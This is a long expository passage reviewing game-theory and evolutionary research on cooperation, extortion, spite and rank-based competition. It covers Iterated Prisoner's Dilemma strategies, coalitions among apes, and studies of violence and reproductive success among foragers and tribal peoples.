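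The published version, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), concludes that no strategy does well in every setting. It also revises the advice of Axelrod, who had recommended programs that were nice, quick to retaliate, ready to forgive, simple and free of envy, by which he meant that they did not try to outscore their opponents. The paper still recommends reciprocity, and being nice when matches are long or mistakes are absent. But it concludes that a successful program should be a little envious, may be clever, and should adapt to how cooperative the others are.

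The trained programs are examples of slightly envious strategies. Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's entries with 209 newer strategies and found that the best programs cooperated with one another and exploited weaker ones. In a sample tournament that Glynatsi and Knight describe, the winner was not nice. It defected about one time in six after a round in which both players had cooperated, and it averaged 2.97 points a round. Three of the next four programs never defected after mutual cooperation, and they averaged between 2.84 and 2.87. In this tournament, exploiting others added a small advantage to a mostly cooperative strategy.

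### Extortion

For thirty years after Axelrod's tournaments, most researchers assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. They found strategies that fix the relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does:

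extorter's score − 1 = χ × (victim's score − 1)

The 1 is each player's payoff in a round of mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is always three times the victim's. These strategies belong to the "zero-determinant" family, named after a step in the proof where a determinant becomes zero.

One such extorter needs to remember only the last round. If both players cooperated, she cooperates again with probability 11/13. The probability is 1/2 if she cooperated and he defected, and 7/26 if she defected and he cooperated. After mutual defection, she never cooperates. If he gives in and cooperates every time, in the long run she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. She averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or 3.73 points, and he averages (7 × 3)/11, or 1.91. Her gain over mutual defection is 2.73 and his is 0.91.

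The extorter's opponent would do no better by resisting. If he always defects, they both end up with 1 point a round. Anything he does to raise his own score raises hers three times as much, but he scores highest by always cooperating. Press and Dyson say that an extorter facing someone who only tries to improve his own score can leave her strategy running without adjusting it.

Her greed does have a limit, because a victim who gains nothing has no reason to cooperate. These are the average scores per round against an opponent who always cooperates:

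| Extortion factor | Extorter | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| Without limit | 4.33 | 1.00 |

Tit for tat is the fair case, with a factor of 1.

When two extorters with a factor of 3 meet, each insists on a gain three times the other's. Both can succeed only if both gains are zero, so each gets 1 point a round. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, argue that this prevents extortion from taking over a population. As extorters spread, they meet each other more often and get only 1 point a round when they do, while someone who always cooperates gets 1.91 against an extorter.

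However, cooperators who never retaliate can't eliminate extorters. When extorters are rare, they get 3.73 from the cooperators, who get 3 from each other. A population of only these two types settles at four extorters for every five cooperators. Tit for tat can drive extorters out. A tit-for-tat player insists on equal scores and an extorter insists on three times its opponent's gain above 1, so in a long match both get 1. Extorters also get 1 from each other, but tit-for-tat players get 3 from each other.

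Adami and Hintze give another example of a strategy that wins its matches but dies out. It belongs to the same family and holds its opponent to exactly 2 points a round. Against win-stay, lose-shift it averages 2.455, so it wins every long match. But two players using it also hold each other to 2, while two win-stay, lose-shift players get 3 each. In Adami and Hintze's simulations, win-stay, lose-shift drove it to extinction from every starting mixture they tried.

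Adami and Hintze also found that exploitation can survive if players recognise their own kind, cooperate with them and exploit everyone else. In one of their examples, such players beat players who always defect once they make up more than 20 per cent of the population. A team from Southampton University won a 2004 tournament in a similar way. It entered 60 programs that recognised each other and colluded to raise the scores of a few, three of which took the top three places. This strategy resembles that of Socrates' gang of thieves, who deal fairly with each other and rob everyone else. Its weakness, according to Adami and Hintze, is that outsiders can learn to imitate the sign of membership.

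Real people may also refuse to be extorted. Hilbe and colleagues describe experiments in which people played against either an extortionate or a generous program without knowing what they faced. The extortionate program beat every person it played, but the generous program got a higher average score because people cooperated less with the extorter, even though this cost them money. When people knew that their opponent was a computer, they cooperated about equally with both. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports that the extortionate program did better than the generous one if people knew it was a computer and played for long enough. More than half of the extorters averaged more than they would have got from mutual cooperation.

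A likely explanation is that people refuse unfair terms partly to change the other side's behaviour, and see little point in punishing a machine. A tyrant who convinces his subjects that he will never compromise may benefit in the same way. Power seems to encourage extortion as well. In another experiment that Hilbe and colleagues describe, one player could replace a partner every ten rounds, and the replaced partner earned nothing while waiting. Players with this power learned to get others to cooperate while cooperating much less themselves.

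### Partners and rivals

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies the generous counterpart of extortion, in which a player ensures that she loses more than her opponent whenever cooperation breaks down. Suppose her loss is always twice her opponent's. If he defects often enough to lower his own score from 3 points a round to 2.5, hers falls to 2. He has beaten her, but he would have scored more by cooperating. When Knight and colleagues added a generous program of this kind and several other programs to Axelrod's second tournament, the generous one came first.

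Stewart and Plotkin also calculated how generous such a player can be while her strategy remains robust, meaning that selection never favours its replacement by another. Her loss can be up to about 1.97 times her opponent's in a population of 100, but only 1.5 times in a population of 5. In simulations that began with extorters, populations moved towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy that depends only on the last round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

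Extorters can even help cooperation to begin. Because they never lose to constant defectors, they can become common among them by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then spread. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that this happens in reasonably large populations, but that extorters are not the final outcome of evolution. They also found that when two separate populations evolve against each other, such as a host species and the microbes inside it, the one that evolves more slowly can benefit from extortion because the faster one adapts to its demands.

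Hilbe and colleagues divide most of the well-known strategies into two types. Partners aim to share the rewards of mutual cooperation but punish anyone who exploits them. Rivals never let the other player score higher. In any match that will eventually end, a partner must never be the first to defect and a rival must never be the first to cooperate. If a rival cooperated first, the other player might take advantage and the match might then stop. Two rivals therefore defect against each other throughout. No strategy can be both a partner and a rival unless the match goes on forever. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, found strategies that are both in endless matches, and one of them did very well in a wide range of simulations.

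Partners tend to evolve when populations are large, cooperation brings large gains and mistakes are rare. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that they can evolve even when the gains are very small. In games where the helper gives up nearly as much as the recipient gains, for example 95 per cent, populations of 100 kept falling back into long periods of defection. Under strong selection, populations of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time, provided that between 0.5 and 5 per cent of players tried a random new strategy in each generation.

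According to Nowak, cooperation usually collapses because players become too lenient. When everyone cooperates, retaliation is rarely needed, so players who never retaliate can spread until defectors have easy victims again. In a large population, a steady supply of new strategies slows this process. It also shortens periods of defection, because some of the new strategies resemble tit for tat. But the simulated matches never ended and no player could eliminate a rival, which made conditions much better for cooperation than they are in most struggles for power.

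Rivals do better when matches are short or populations are small. In a small population, a player can get ahead by lowering the scores of the few others, even if his own score is poor. The constant defector who came last against two tit-for-tat players, with 28 points to their 39, would have beaten just one of them by 14 points to 9. Many struggles for power end with only a few contenders. Someone who has risen through a large organisation by being a reliable partner may then face a single opponent who only needs to finish ahead of her.

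## Contests in which only rank counts

When two contenders are left and only one of them can win, points that both receive are worth nothing to either. Subtracting B's score from A's in each cell of the prisoner's dilemma gives A's lead over B:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0 | −5 |
| **A defects** | 5 | 0 |

A's lead is B's deficit, so the game is now zero-sum. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, point out that subtracting the opponent's payoff from one's own makes any symmetric two-player game zero-sum. Defecting is still A's better move whatever B does. But mutual cooperation used to earn each player 2 points more than mutual defection, and now both earn each player zero.

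Repeating the game therefore no longer rewards niceness. In the ordinary game, a player who defects risks losing 2 points in every later round, and this risk can keep two selfish players cooperating. When only rank counts, the players end up level whether they both cooperate for a hundred rounds or both defect, so the threat of withdrawing cooperation deters neither of them.

Retaliation still limits the damage. Tit for tat never falls more than 5 points behind, and Duersch and colleagues proved that this holds even against an opponent who knows all its moves in advance. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, is also unbeatable in this sense, according to *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025). Tit for tat can fall 5 points behind because it opens with cooperation. A player who defects in the first round and copies his opponent after that can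 never fall behind. Five points hardly matter in a 200-round match if the players want high scores, but they are enough to lose a struggle for power in which only rank counts.

Copying protects a player less when there are more than two moves. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always copies his opponent's last move can lose every round to an opponent who has noticed.

Most rivals care about both points and rank. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which a player subtracts a fraction β of his opponent's score from his own. If β is 0 he cares only about his own points, and if it is 1 he cares only about rank. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 3(1 − β) to him, betraying a cooperator is worth 5, and suffering a betrayal is worth −5β. With these values, Axelrod and Hamilton's condition for tit for tat to resist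 every invader becomes:

*w* ≥ (2 + 3β)/(3 + 2β)

When β is 0, the threshold is two thirds, as before, which corresponds to matches of three rounds on average. When β is 0.5, matches have to last eight rounds on average, and when it is 0.9 they have to last 48. When β is 1, no finite match is long enough.

Which programs selection favours also depends on how it picks winners. Axelrod ranked programs by their average scores, but in a knockout tournament, a player who narrowly beats each opponent advances, however few points he has. Morgan and Steiglitz modelled selection that, like a knockout, acts on who does better within each pair. In a tournament of 204 strategies, *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that the programs with the most wins behaved like extorters and often got stuck in mutual defection, while the programs with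 the highest scores did not extort each other.

### Spite in small populations

Someone who cares only about rank will accept a loss to hurt a rival, as long as the rival loses more. In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), Hamilton called this spite and asked whether evolution could favour it. Spite seems unlikely to evolve at first, because an animal that gives up food to destroy more of its neighbour's has less left for its own young.

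Hamilton's answer depended on relatedness. A gene for helping can spread if the animals it helps are more likely than average to carry it. Similarly, a gene for harming can spread if its victims are less likely than average to carry it. An animal is itself part of the population, so every other animal is slightly less related to it than the average is. In a population of *N*, this makes its relatedness to a random other animal −1/(*N* − 1). An act that costs the attacker *c* and its victim *h* can then spread if:

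*h*/(*N* − 1) > *c*

The economist Mark Schaffer (1988) used game theory in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* to show that in a finite population, selection favours players who act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This spite is stronger in smaller populations.

Suppose everyone has 10 points, and one player gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of another's. If there are only two players, he now leads by 9 to 7. If there are four, he has 9 and the other three average 9, so he has gained nothing on them on average. If there are 101, he has 9 and the others average 9.97. Harming one rival helps him less as the number of players grows, because he alone gives up a point, while most of his competitors lose nothing and also benefit from the victim's weakness. The benefit shrinks much less if a single act can hurt all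 his competitors at once, as when a merchant bribes an official to close the port to everyone else.

For a population of two, Schaffer's theory and the table of leads give the same answer. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) note in *Unbeatable Imitation* that Schaffer observed that the stable strategies are the equilibria of the game in which each player cares only about the difference in scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stable strategy is to defect.

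Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that much of what biologists have called spite is really selfishness. An animal that harms others at random does not harm itself if more of its offspring survive because they face less competition. On their account, an animal is truly spiteful only if it picks out victims less related to it than the others who benefit. But they agree that small populations favour harming others. Their example is male fig wasps, which fight over females inside a fig and fight more intensely when there are fewer males.

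Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's idea to states. Two equally strong states can divide a prize peacefully or fight over it. A government that simply wants as much as it can get should accept any share above a quarter. In a war it would have an even chance of the whole prize but would spend a quarter of the prize's value on fighting. If successful governments are the ones that others copy, however, what counts is doing better than other governments. The smallest share that a state accepts is then *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of states:

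| Number of states | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 28% |
| Very many | 25% |

With only two states, each would refuse an offer of 49 per cent of the prize and go to war, even though each would then spend half the prize's value on fighting and expect no net gain. A government concerned with rank has reason to refuse, because accepting would leave the other side slightly ahead. Real governments copy one another much less reliably than offspring inherit genes, so the exact percentages should not be taken too seriously.

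### A prize for finishing ahead

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) tested how people behave when ranking higher earns a reward. Fifty-one pairs of first-year biology students at the University of Kiel played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many there would be. Mutual cooperation earned each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10. A player who defected against a cooperator got €0.50, and the cooperator got nothing.

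In 18 pairs, one player, picked at random, could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10 per cent more than the other over the whole game. In another 18 pairs, either player could win it. The remaining 15 pairs had no prize for finishing ahead. Players in all three groups could also earn €5 each if their pair did well enough together, which gave them some reason to cooperate. The results were:

| | No prize | One player could win | Either player could win |
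|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative moves** | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| **Rounds of mutual defection** | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| **Earnings per player per round, without the prize** | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

The prize made people less cooperative and reduced what they earned from the game itself. Where only one player could win it, 10 of the 18 eligible players did. Those Becks and Milinski classified as extorters earned less from the game than the generous players in pairs without a prize, because their partners often retaliated. But the €10 prize more than made up for this. It exceeded the roughly €9.30 that the average player in the prize groups earned from all 49 rounds.

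Retaliation did not make the extorters more cooperative. In the pairs where one player could win the prize, most extorters returned cooperation even less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. In the pairs without a prize, nobody seemed to play extortion, and some players were consistently generous.

The differences between the groups suggest that a large enough reward for rank can make ordinary students behave much more ruthlessly, even when their partners can retaliate. The experiment doesn't show that extortion reliably wins the prize, because finishing at least 10 per cent ahead was one of the criteria for classing someone as an extorter. That classification doesn't affect the differences between the groups.

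Afterwards, the players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players averaged 2.0, while extorters in the pairs where only one player could win averaged 5.1. A bad rating did not hurt the extorters in this experiment, because they never had to find another partner.

### When victory removes the rival

In a struggle for power, the winner may never have to deal with the loser again. Suppose two generals have fought each other to a standstill for years, and each thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that they will still be facing each other next season. Both have good reason to respect a truce and exchange prisoners. If one then surrounds the other's army, that chance might fall to 20 per cent, well below the two thirds that tit for tat needs. As victory approaches, future dealings become less likely, so the stronger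 general has less and less reason to keep his word.

The weaker general can foresee this. An offer of mercy means little if nobody can punish the victor for breaking it, so the weaker general may attack while he still has an army. His rival can foresee that and may attack even earlier. Cooperation can therefore collapse long before anyone is close to winning, much as it does when players know which round will be the last.

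A long future can encourage an attack. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) had 72 students in Los Angeles play a game in which two players competed for 100 points in each round. If both settled, they split the points, but each had to spend 30 on defence in every round, leaving 20. If either fought, the computer picked a winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 of the points in the first round, and both players still had to spend points on defence. After that, the winner got all 100 points in every round and spent nothing on defence, while the loser got nothing.

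The players knew the probability that each round would be followed by another:

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future discourages betrayal in Axelrod's game, but here it makes fighting more profitable, because the winner has more time to enjoy the prize without paying for defence. With these payoffs, even players who didn't care about rank and only wanted as many points as possible should have fought whenever the chance of another round was above one third.

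The experiment shows that people respond to such incentives, but not how common those incentives are in real conflicts. A settlement also lasted for the whole match, so players had no chance to build trust or break a truce later. *The Costs of Conflict* objects that the game makes war equally destructive no matter how heavily armed the two sides are. If better-armed rivals did more damage, they would have more reason to cooperate.

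### The cost of fighting

Biologists use the hawk-dove game to explain how the risk of injury can limit aggression. Two animals compete for a prize worth 4 points. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses 10 points. A dove makes threats but retreats if its opponent attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, so they average −3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average 2 each.

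If a share *p* of a large population are hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 7*p* points and a dove averages 2 − 2*p*. The two averages are equal when 40 per cent are hawks. Hawks do better and spread when they are rarer than that, but when they are more common they injure one another so often that doves do better. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent hawks, where everyone averages 1.2 points, compared with 2 if everyone were a dove.

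This limit doesn't apply to two rivals who care only about rank. Two hawks have the same expected score, but a dove facing a hawk ends up 4 points behind. Each rival should therefore fight, however many points an injury takes away. Among more than two animals, hawks still do better when the population is small. In a population of *N*, hawks and doves score equally when there are 0.4*N* + 1 hawks, which is 41% of a population of 100 but 50% of a population of 10. A hawk can't meet itself, so it meets slightly fewer hawks than a dove does, and this matters more in a small population.

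Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded that contests between evenly matched animals usually lead to such mixtures, but that most real contests are probably uneven. One animal may be larger, have better weapons or have more to gain. An animal that can see it would probably lose may give way without a fight. This prevents injuries, but it rewards strength rather than niceness.

### A third player

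Adding a third player can make cooperation useful even when only rank counts. Suppose A, B and C play one another. A and B cooperate with each other and defect against C, who defects against both. A and B each score 3 points against each other and 1 against C, for a total of 4. C scores 1 against each of them, for a total of 2. Nobody can outscore a constant defector in a match against it, so A can overtake C only with points from B.

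A and B don't have to plan this in advance. In the earlier ten-round example, two players who used tit for tat both finished ahead of a constant defector, although neither was ever the first to defect. They trailed him by 15 points to 16 after four rounds but led by 19 to 18 after five.

Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) makes a similar point about states. If there are only two, each may refuse a deal that helps the other more. With more than two, concern about relative gains is much less of an obstacle to cooperation, because a state that refuses every deal that benefits its partner more may fall behind others that accept such deals.

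B can still do better in a single round by betraying A, which gives B 6 points, C 2 and A 1. The alliance therefore also depends on the prospect of future cooperation, which defeating C may remove. Octavian and Antony ruled the Roman world with Lepidus until 36 BC, when Octavian removed Lepidus from power. Within five years, Octavian and Antony were at war.

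## Coalitions against a dominant individual

In the earlier three-player example, A and B overtook C by scoring points from each other. In a fight, they could combine their strength. Suppose three men have strengths of 4, 3 and 3, and the stronger side always wins. The strongest man can beat either of the others alone, but together they beat him by 6 to 4. If the strengths are 7, 3 and 3, he beats the other two combined by 7 to 6. A man needs more than half of the total strength to be safe from all the others together. The strongest man has 40 per cent in the first case and 54 per cent in the second.

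When the strengths are 4, 3 and 3, the two weaker men have good reason to ally with each other. If one of them helps the strongest man get rid of the other, he then faces the strongest man alone and loses by 4 to 3. If the two weaker men get rid of the strongest, they are evenly matched afterwards. This reasoning does not depend on how the strongest man behaves. Bullying gives the others a motive to unite, but they might also remove him if he is gentle, because he is in their way.

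The weaker men still have to act together. Whoever attacks first may end up fighting alone, so each would rather the others went first. Many animals never solve this problem. The heaviest male northern elephant seals get most of the matings, according to *Male–male social bonding, coalitionary support and reproductive success in wild Guinea baboons*, but male lions take over prides in coalitions, and larger coalitions do better.

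### Alliances among apes and monkeys

The best-known struggle of this kind took place among three male chimpanzees at a zoo in Arnhem, in the Netherlands. The primatologist Frans de Waal described them in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). Luit overthrew the old leader, Yeroen, in 1976 with help from a younger male, Nikkie. Yeroen then sided with Nikkie, who became leader but could not control Luit alone. Because Nikkie needed his support, Yeroen could mate more often than he had under Luit. When Nikkie and Yeroen fell out in 1980, Luit took over again. About ten weeks later, the two attacked him at night, and he died of his wounds.

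Luit's death shows that a coalition can kill a strong individual. It does not show that coalitions target the worst behaved, since Luit was not obviously a tyrant and, as leader, had often sided with the losers in other chimpanzees' fights. The three chimpanzees were also shut in their night quarters together, so Luit could not escape as a wild chimpanzee might have.

Alliances help males in the wild too. *Social Bonds Enhance Reproductive Success in Male Macaques* (Schülke, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2010) followed male Assamese macaques, which leave the group they grew up in and so have to make allies among strangers. Males with strong bonds formed more coalitions, coalitions predicted higher rank later, and higher rank brought more offspring.

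In *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees*, Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues (2021) examined 56 infants of known paternity at Gombe in Tanzania. For each male, they counted the other males he spent an unusual amount of time with. A male whose count was one standard deviation above average had 63 per cent higher odds of fathering a given infant than a male of the same age and rank with an average count. Subordinate males also did better if they had a strong bond with the alpha, the top-ranking male, who seems to let his friends mate. The alphas fathered 20 per cent of the infants, and males at each rank from second to tenth fathered between 7 and 10 per cent.

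The males with many bonds tended to form coalitions with males who did not support each other. Feldblum and colleagues suggest that this gives them leverage, as Yeroen had at Arnhem, because two rivals may both want their help. The evidence is a correlation, however. A healthy, confident male might attract more allies and more mates even if his allies contribute little to his mating success.

Males who get on well with each other may still treat females badly. An earlier study led by Joseph Feldblum, *Sexually coercive male chimpanzees sire more offspring* (2014), used 17 years of records from the same chimpanzee community and found that high-ranking males who were often aggressive towards females fathered more offspring. Attacks predicted paternity only when the female did not have the genital swelling that signals fertility, which suggests that long-term intimidation works. Duke Today (2014)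 warned against applying the result to people, because human mating is very different. But the chimpanzee result is a clear case of ruthless conduct succeeding where the victims rarely unite against it.

### Bonobos

Among bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, uniting seems to have helped the victims of aggression. Females are smaller than males but often outrank them, partly because they support each other in fights. Many researchers have concluded that bonobos "domesticated" themselves. On this theory, plentiful food let females stay together, they resisted aggressive males and preferred to mate with gentler ones, and over many generations the males became less aggressive.

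Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, tested part of this theory by following 12 male bonobos in the Congo and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe. Aggressive acts by or against these males were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos, and 3.0 times as frequent when only acts with physical contact were counted. Male bonobos attacked other males more often than male chimpanzees did, but attacked females less often.

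Aggression also seemed to benefit the bonobos who used it. Males who made more physical attacks mated more often with females showing full swellings. The link was less certain when threats and chases were included. The two males with the highest rates of physical attack had fathered 80 per cent of the offspring sired by the males in the study. At another site, the alpha males fathered 9 of 11 infants, according to *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba*.

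Mouginot and colleagues think coalitions may explain why male chimpanzees fight less often than male bonobos. Allies took part in 13.2 per cent of the male chimpanzees' attacks and 1.0 per cent of the male bonobos'. A chimpanzee who starts a fight may therefore face several opponents, who may kill him. In the hawk-dove game, if an injury loses a player 20 points instead of 10, the stable share of hawks falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The threat of a coalition can likewise make fights less common, although those that do happen may be deadlier.

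Other comparisons differ on which species is more aggressive. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species, but large differences between groups. Bonobo females attacked males more than chimpanzee females did. Bryon and colleagues cite a field study of two other wild groups in which male chimpanzees made more physical attacks than male bonobos.

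Brian Hare, who helped develop the self-domestication theory, conceded to The New York Times (2024) that parts of it need refinement, but pointed out that chimpanzees kill each other and bonobos don't. Researchers have not confirmed any case of one bonobo killing another. The bonobo evidence gives some support to the idea that allied females can restrain males, but very little to the idea that aggressive males lose to gentle ones.

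### Foragers and would-be bullies

Many hunter-gatherer bands have no chief who can give orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued, most notably in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), that some people in these bands would like to be chief, but the others avoid being dominated by joining together to dominate anyone who tries. He saw this as an inversion of the usual primate hierarchy and called it a "reverse dominance hierarchy".

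The band usually begins with mild measures. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people belittle a successful hunter's kill so that he won't become arrogant. If a man starts giving orders, others laugh at him or ignore him. If he persists, they may move away or expel him, and if he is violent they may kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded one such killing in a !Kung community. The men ambushed /Twi, who had killed several people, and shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, both men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared responsibility.

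Weapons and language make such coalitions easier and reduce the danger of attacking first. A poisoned arrow lets a weak man kill a strong one from a distance. Language lets people find out who else is angry, agree on a plan and persuade the bully's brothers not to avenge him.

One objection is that recent foragers may be a poor guide to ancient ones. Many live on land that farmers didn't want, and some prehistoric foragers may have had richer territories and more powerful leaders. The foragers of North America's northwest coast, who could store large quantities of salmon, had chiefs and slaves. Even in bands without chiefs, men may have more say than women, and respected men tend to have more children.

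The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees that forager norms held back violent competition, but thinks selection then favoured people who could evade those norms. In his view, foragers became cleverer largely by pretending to serve the whole group while conspiring with allies. If so, a reverse dominance hierarchy punishes open bullying but may reward less visible ruthlessness. Hanson offers this as an interpretation of human history, not a measured result. It fits Boehm's account in one respect, since the people who kill a bully also have to conspire.

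### Wrangham's execution hypothesis

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that killing bullies changed human nature. He distinguishes reactive aggression, such as lashing out at an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and aimed at a goal. People have much less reactive aggression than chimpanzees, but they are very good at planned violence.

Wrangham argues that once people could talk well enough to plot, groups of men began to execute men who were persistently violent. Hot-tempered men left fewer descendants, so over at least 300,000 years people became calmer. Executions did not select against planned violence in the same way, because executions are themselves planned violence, and the men who survived were those who could control their tempers and work with others to kill.

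Wrangham also points out that domestic animals tend to have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild ancestors, and that modern humans differ from earlier ones in similar ways. Silver foxes that Soviet scientists bred for tameness became friendly within a few decades, and some developed floppy ears and white patches.

Executions could be rare and still have this effect. Three hundred thousand years is about 12,000 human generations. If people with an inherited hot temper left 0.1 per cent fewer descendants in each generation, their number relative to everyone else would fall about 160,000-fold. But this assumes that their temper brought no compensating benefits. If those who escaped execution won enough extra mates to make up for the deaths, selection would not reduce hot temper.

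The main difficulty with the theory that executing bullies made humans tamer is that nobody knows how often prehistoric people did this, or whether those killed had fewer children than others. Cooking and softer food might explain humans' smaller teeth, and women's choice of calmer partners might have tamed men without any killing. The foxes in the domestication experiment came from fur farms that had already bred them for generations, so some of their unusual features may be older than the experiment. Bonobos are a less convincing parallel than they used to be, because aggressive males now seem to father many of the young.

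A group that can execute a bully can also execute someone who has harmed nobody. Among the Gebusi of New Guinea, for example, people killed neighbours they blamed for causing deaths by sorcery. Selection of this kind might favour conformity, or having powerful friends, as much as a mild temper. Even if Wrangham is right, his theory only partly supports the idea that niceness helps, because it implies that hot-tempered bullies lose but patient conspirators do not.

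### Whether killers have more children

Whether violent men had more children than others matters for Wrangham's hypothesis. The most famous data come from Yanomamö villages in the Amazon forest. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, Chagnon (1988) reported that violence caused about 30 per cent of deaths among adult men in the area he studied. He compared 137 *unokais*, men who had performed the purification ritual that follows a killing, with 243 men who had not. The *unokais* averaged 1.63 wives and 4.91 children, and the others averaged 0.63 wives and 1.59 children.

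Much of that difference is due to age. More than half of the *unokais* were over 40, compared with fewer than a fifth of the other men. Chagnon also gave the averages by estimated age:

| Age | Children per *unokai* | Children per other man |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 2.83 | 2.02 |
| 41 and over | 6.99 | 4.19 |

If the other men had been spread across these age groups in the same proportions as the *unokais*, they would have averaged 3.02 children, and the *unokais* would have had about 1.6 times as many instead of about 3.1 times.

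The anthropologist Douglas Fry objects that the oldest group spans more than 30 years, so the *unokais* in it may be much older than the rest. In an online exchange reproduced as *The discussion* (Chagnon and Fry, 2011), he calculated that properly adjusting for age removes 56 per cent of the original difference, and that also adjusting for headmen, who have many wives, could remove all of it. Chagnon replied that the men in each group were of comparable age, though he had estimated their ages by looking at them. He also accused Fry of misunderstanding how Yanomamö leadership works.

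Removing headmen from the comparison may hide part of the effect it is meant to measure. According to Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*, 12 of the 13 headmen were killers, and the other had only recently become headman. If men become headmen partly by killing, the extra wives of headmen are one of the rewards of killing. But if they become headmen because they have many relatives, and then have to lead raids, their extra wives may have little to do with the killing.

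Chagnon also left out children whose fathers had died. If many men died trying to become *unokais*, the survivors' large families would make killing look more advantageous than it was, just as a list of successful tyrants does for tyranny. He doubted this mattered much because most recent victims were women or young men who were unlikely to have killed anyone, but he did not have the victims' full histories.

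Critics also question the measure of killing. Singing to the Plants (2009) points out that a man might perform the ritual after shooting an arrow into a corpse or claiming to have killed by magic. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson attributes the wars largely to competition for Western goods such as steel tools. In *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami* (2015), he disputes Chagnon's view that men fight mainly over women, revenge and status.

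Even if the numbers are right, the *unokais* were not necessarily ruthless. Sixty per cent of them had taken part in only one killing, and most killings were in revenge for earlier ones. Nice people can retaliate, although Yanomamö raiders often killed the first man they met rather than the original killer. Chagnon described one village that did not retaliate for about a year after raiders killed its headman. Its people took refuge with neighbours, who seduced some of the women and took others by force. The villagers regained their independence only after they began to raid again. This suggests that failing to retaliate was dangerous, but it is not evidence that striking first was wise.

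The Waorani of Ecuador were even more violent than the Yanomamö. Yet their more aggressive warriors had no more wives or children than milder ones, and had fewer children who survived to reproductive age, according to Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl*. The study it describes, *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues, 2009), reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors. It included dead men and counted raids rather than relying on a ritual, which avoids two of the objections to Chagnon's study.

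Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge explains the difference between the Yanomamö and the Waorani. The Yanomamö had peaceful periods between wars, when a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani had none, and sometimes attacked people over events in their grandparents' time. When peaceful contact with outsiders began in 1958, only about 500 Waorani were left, and Beckerman thinks they were well on the way to wiping themselves out. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of only two peoples cannot rule out other causes.

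A third people, the Nyangatom of East Africa, raid their neighbours for cattle. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham (2014) found that among 29 elders, those remembered as prolific raiders had more wives and children. Among 91 younger men, raiding brought no such advantage. A groom's family needs more than 30 cattle for a marriage, and a young raider usually must give captured animals to older relatives, so any reward comes late. The sample of elders left out raiders who had died young. The raiders mostly stole from outsiders by stealth and shared the proceeds at home, which is quite different from bullying the people they lived with.

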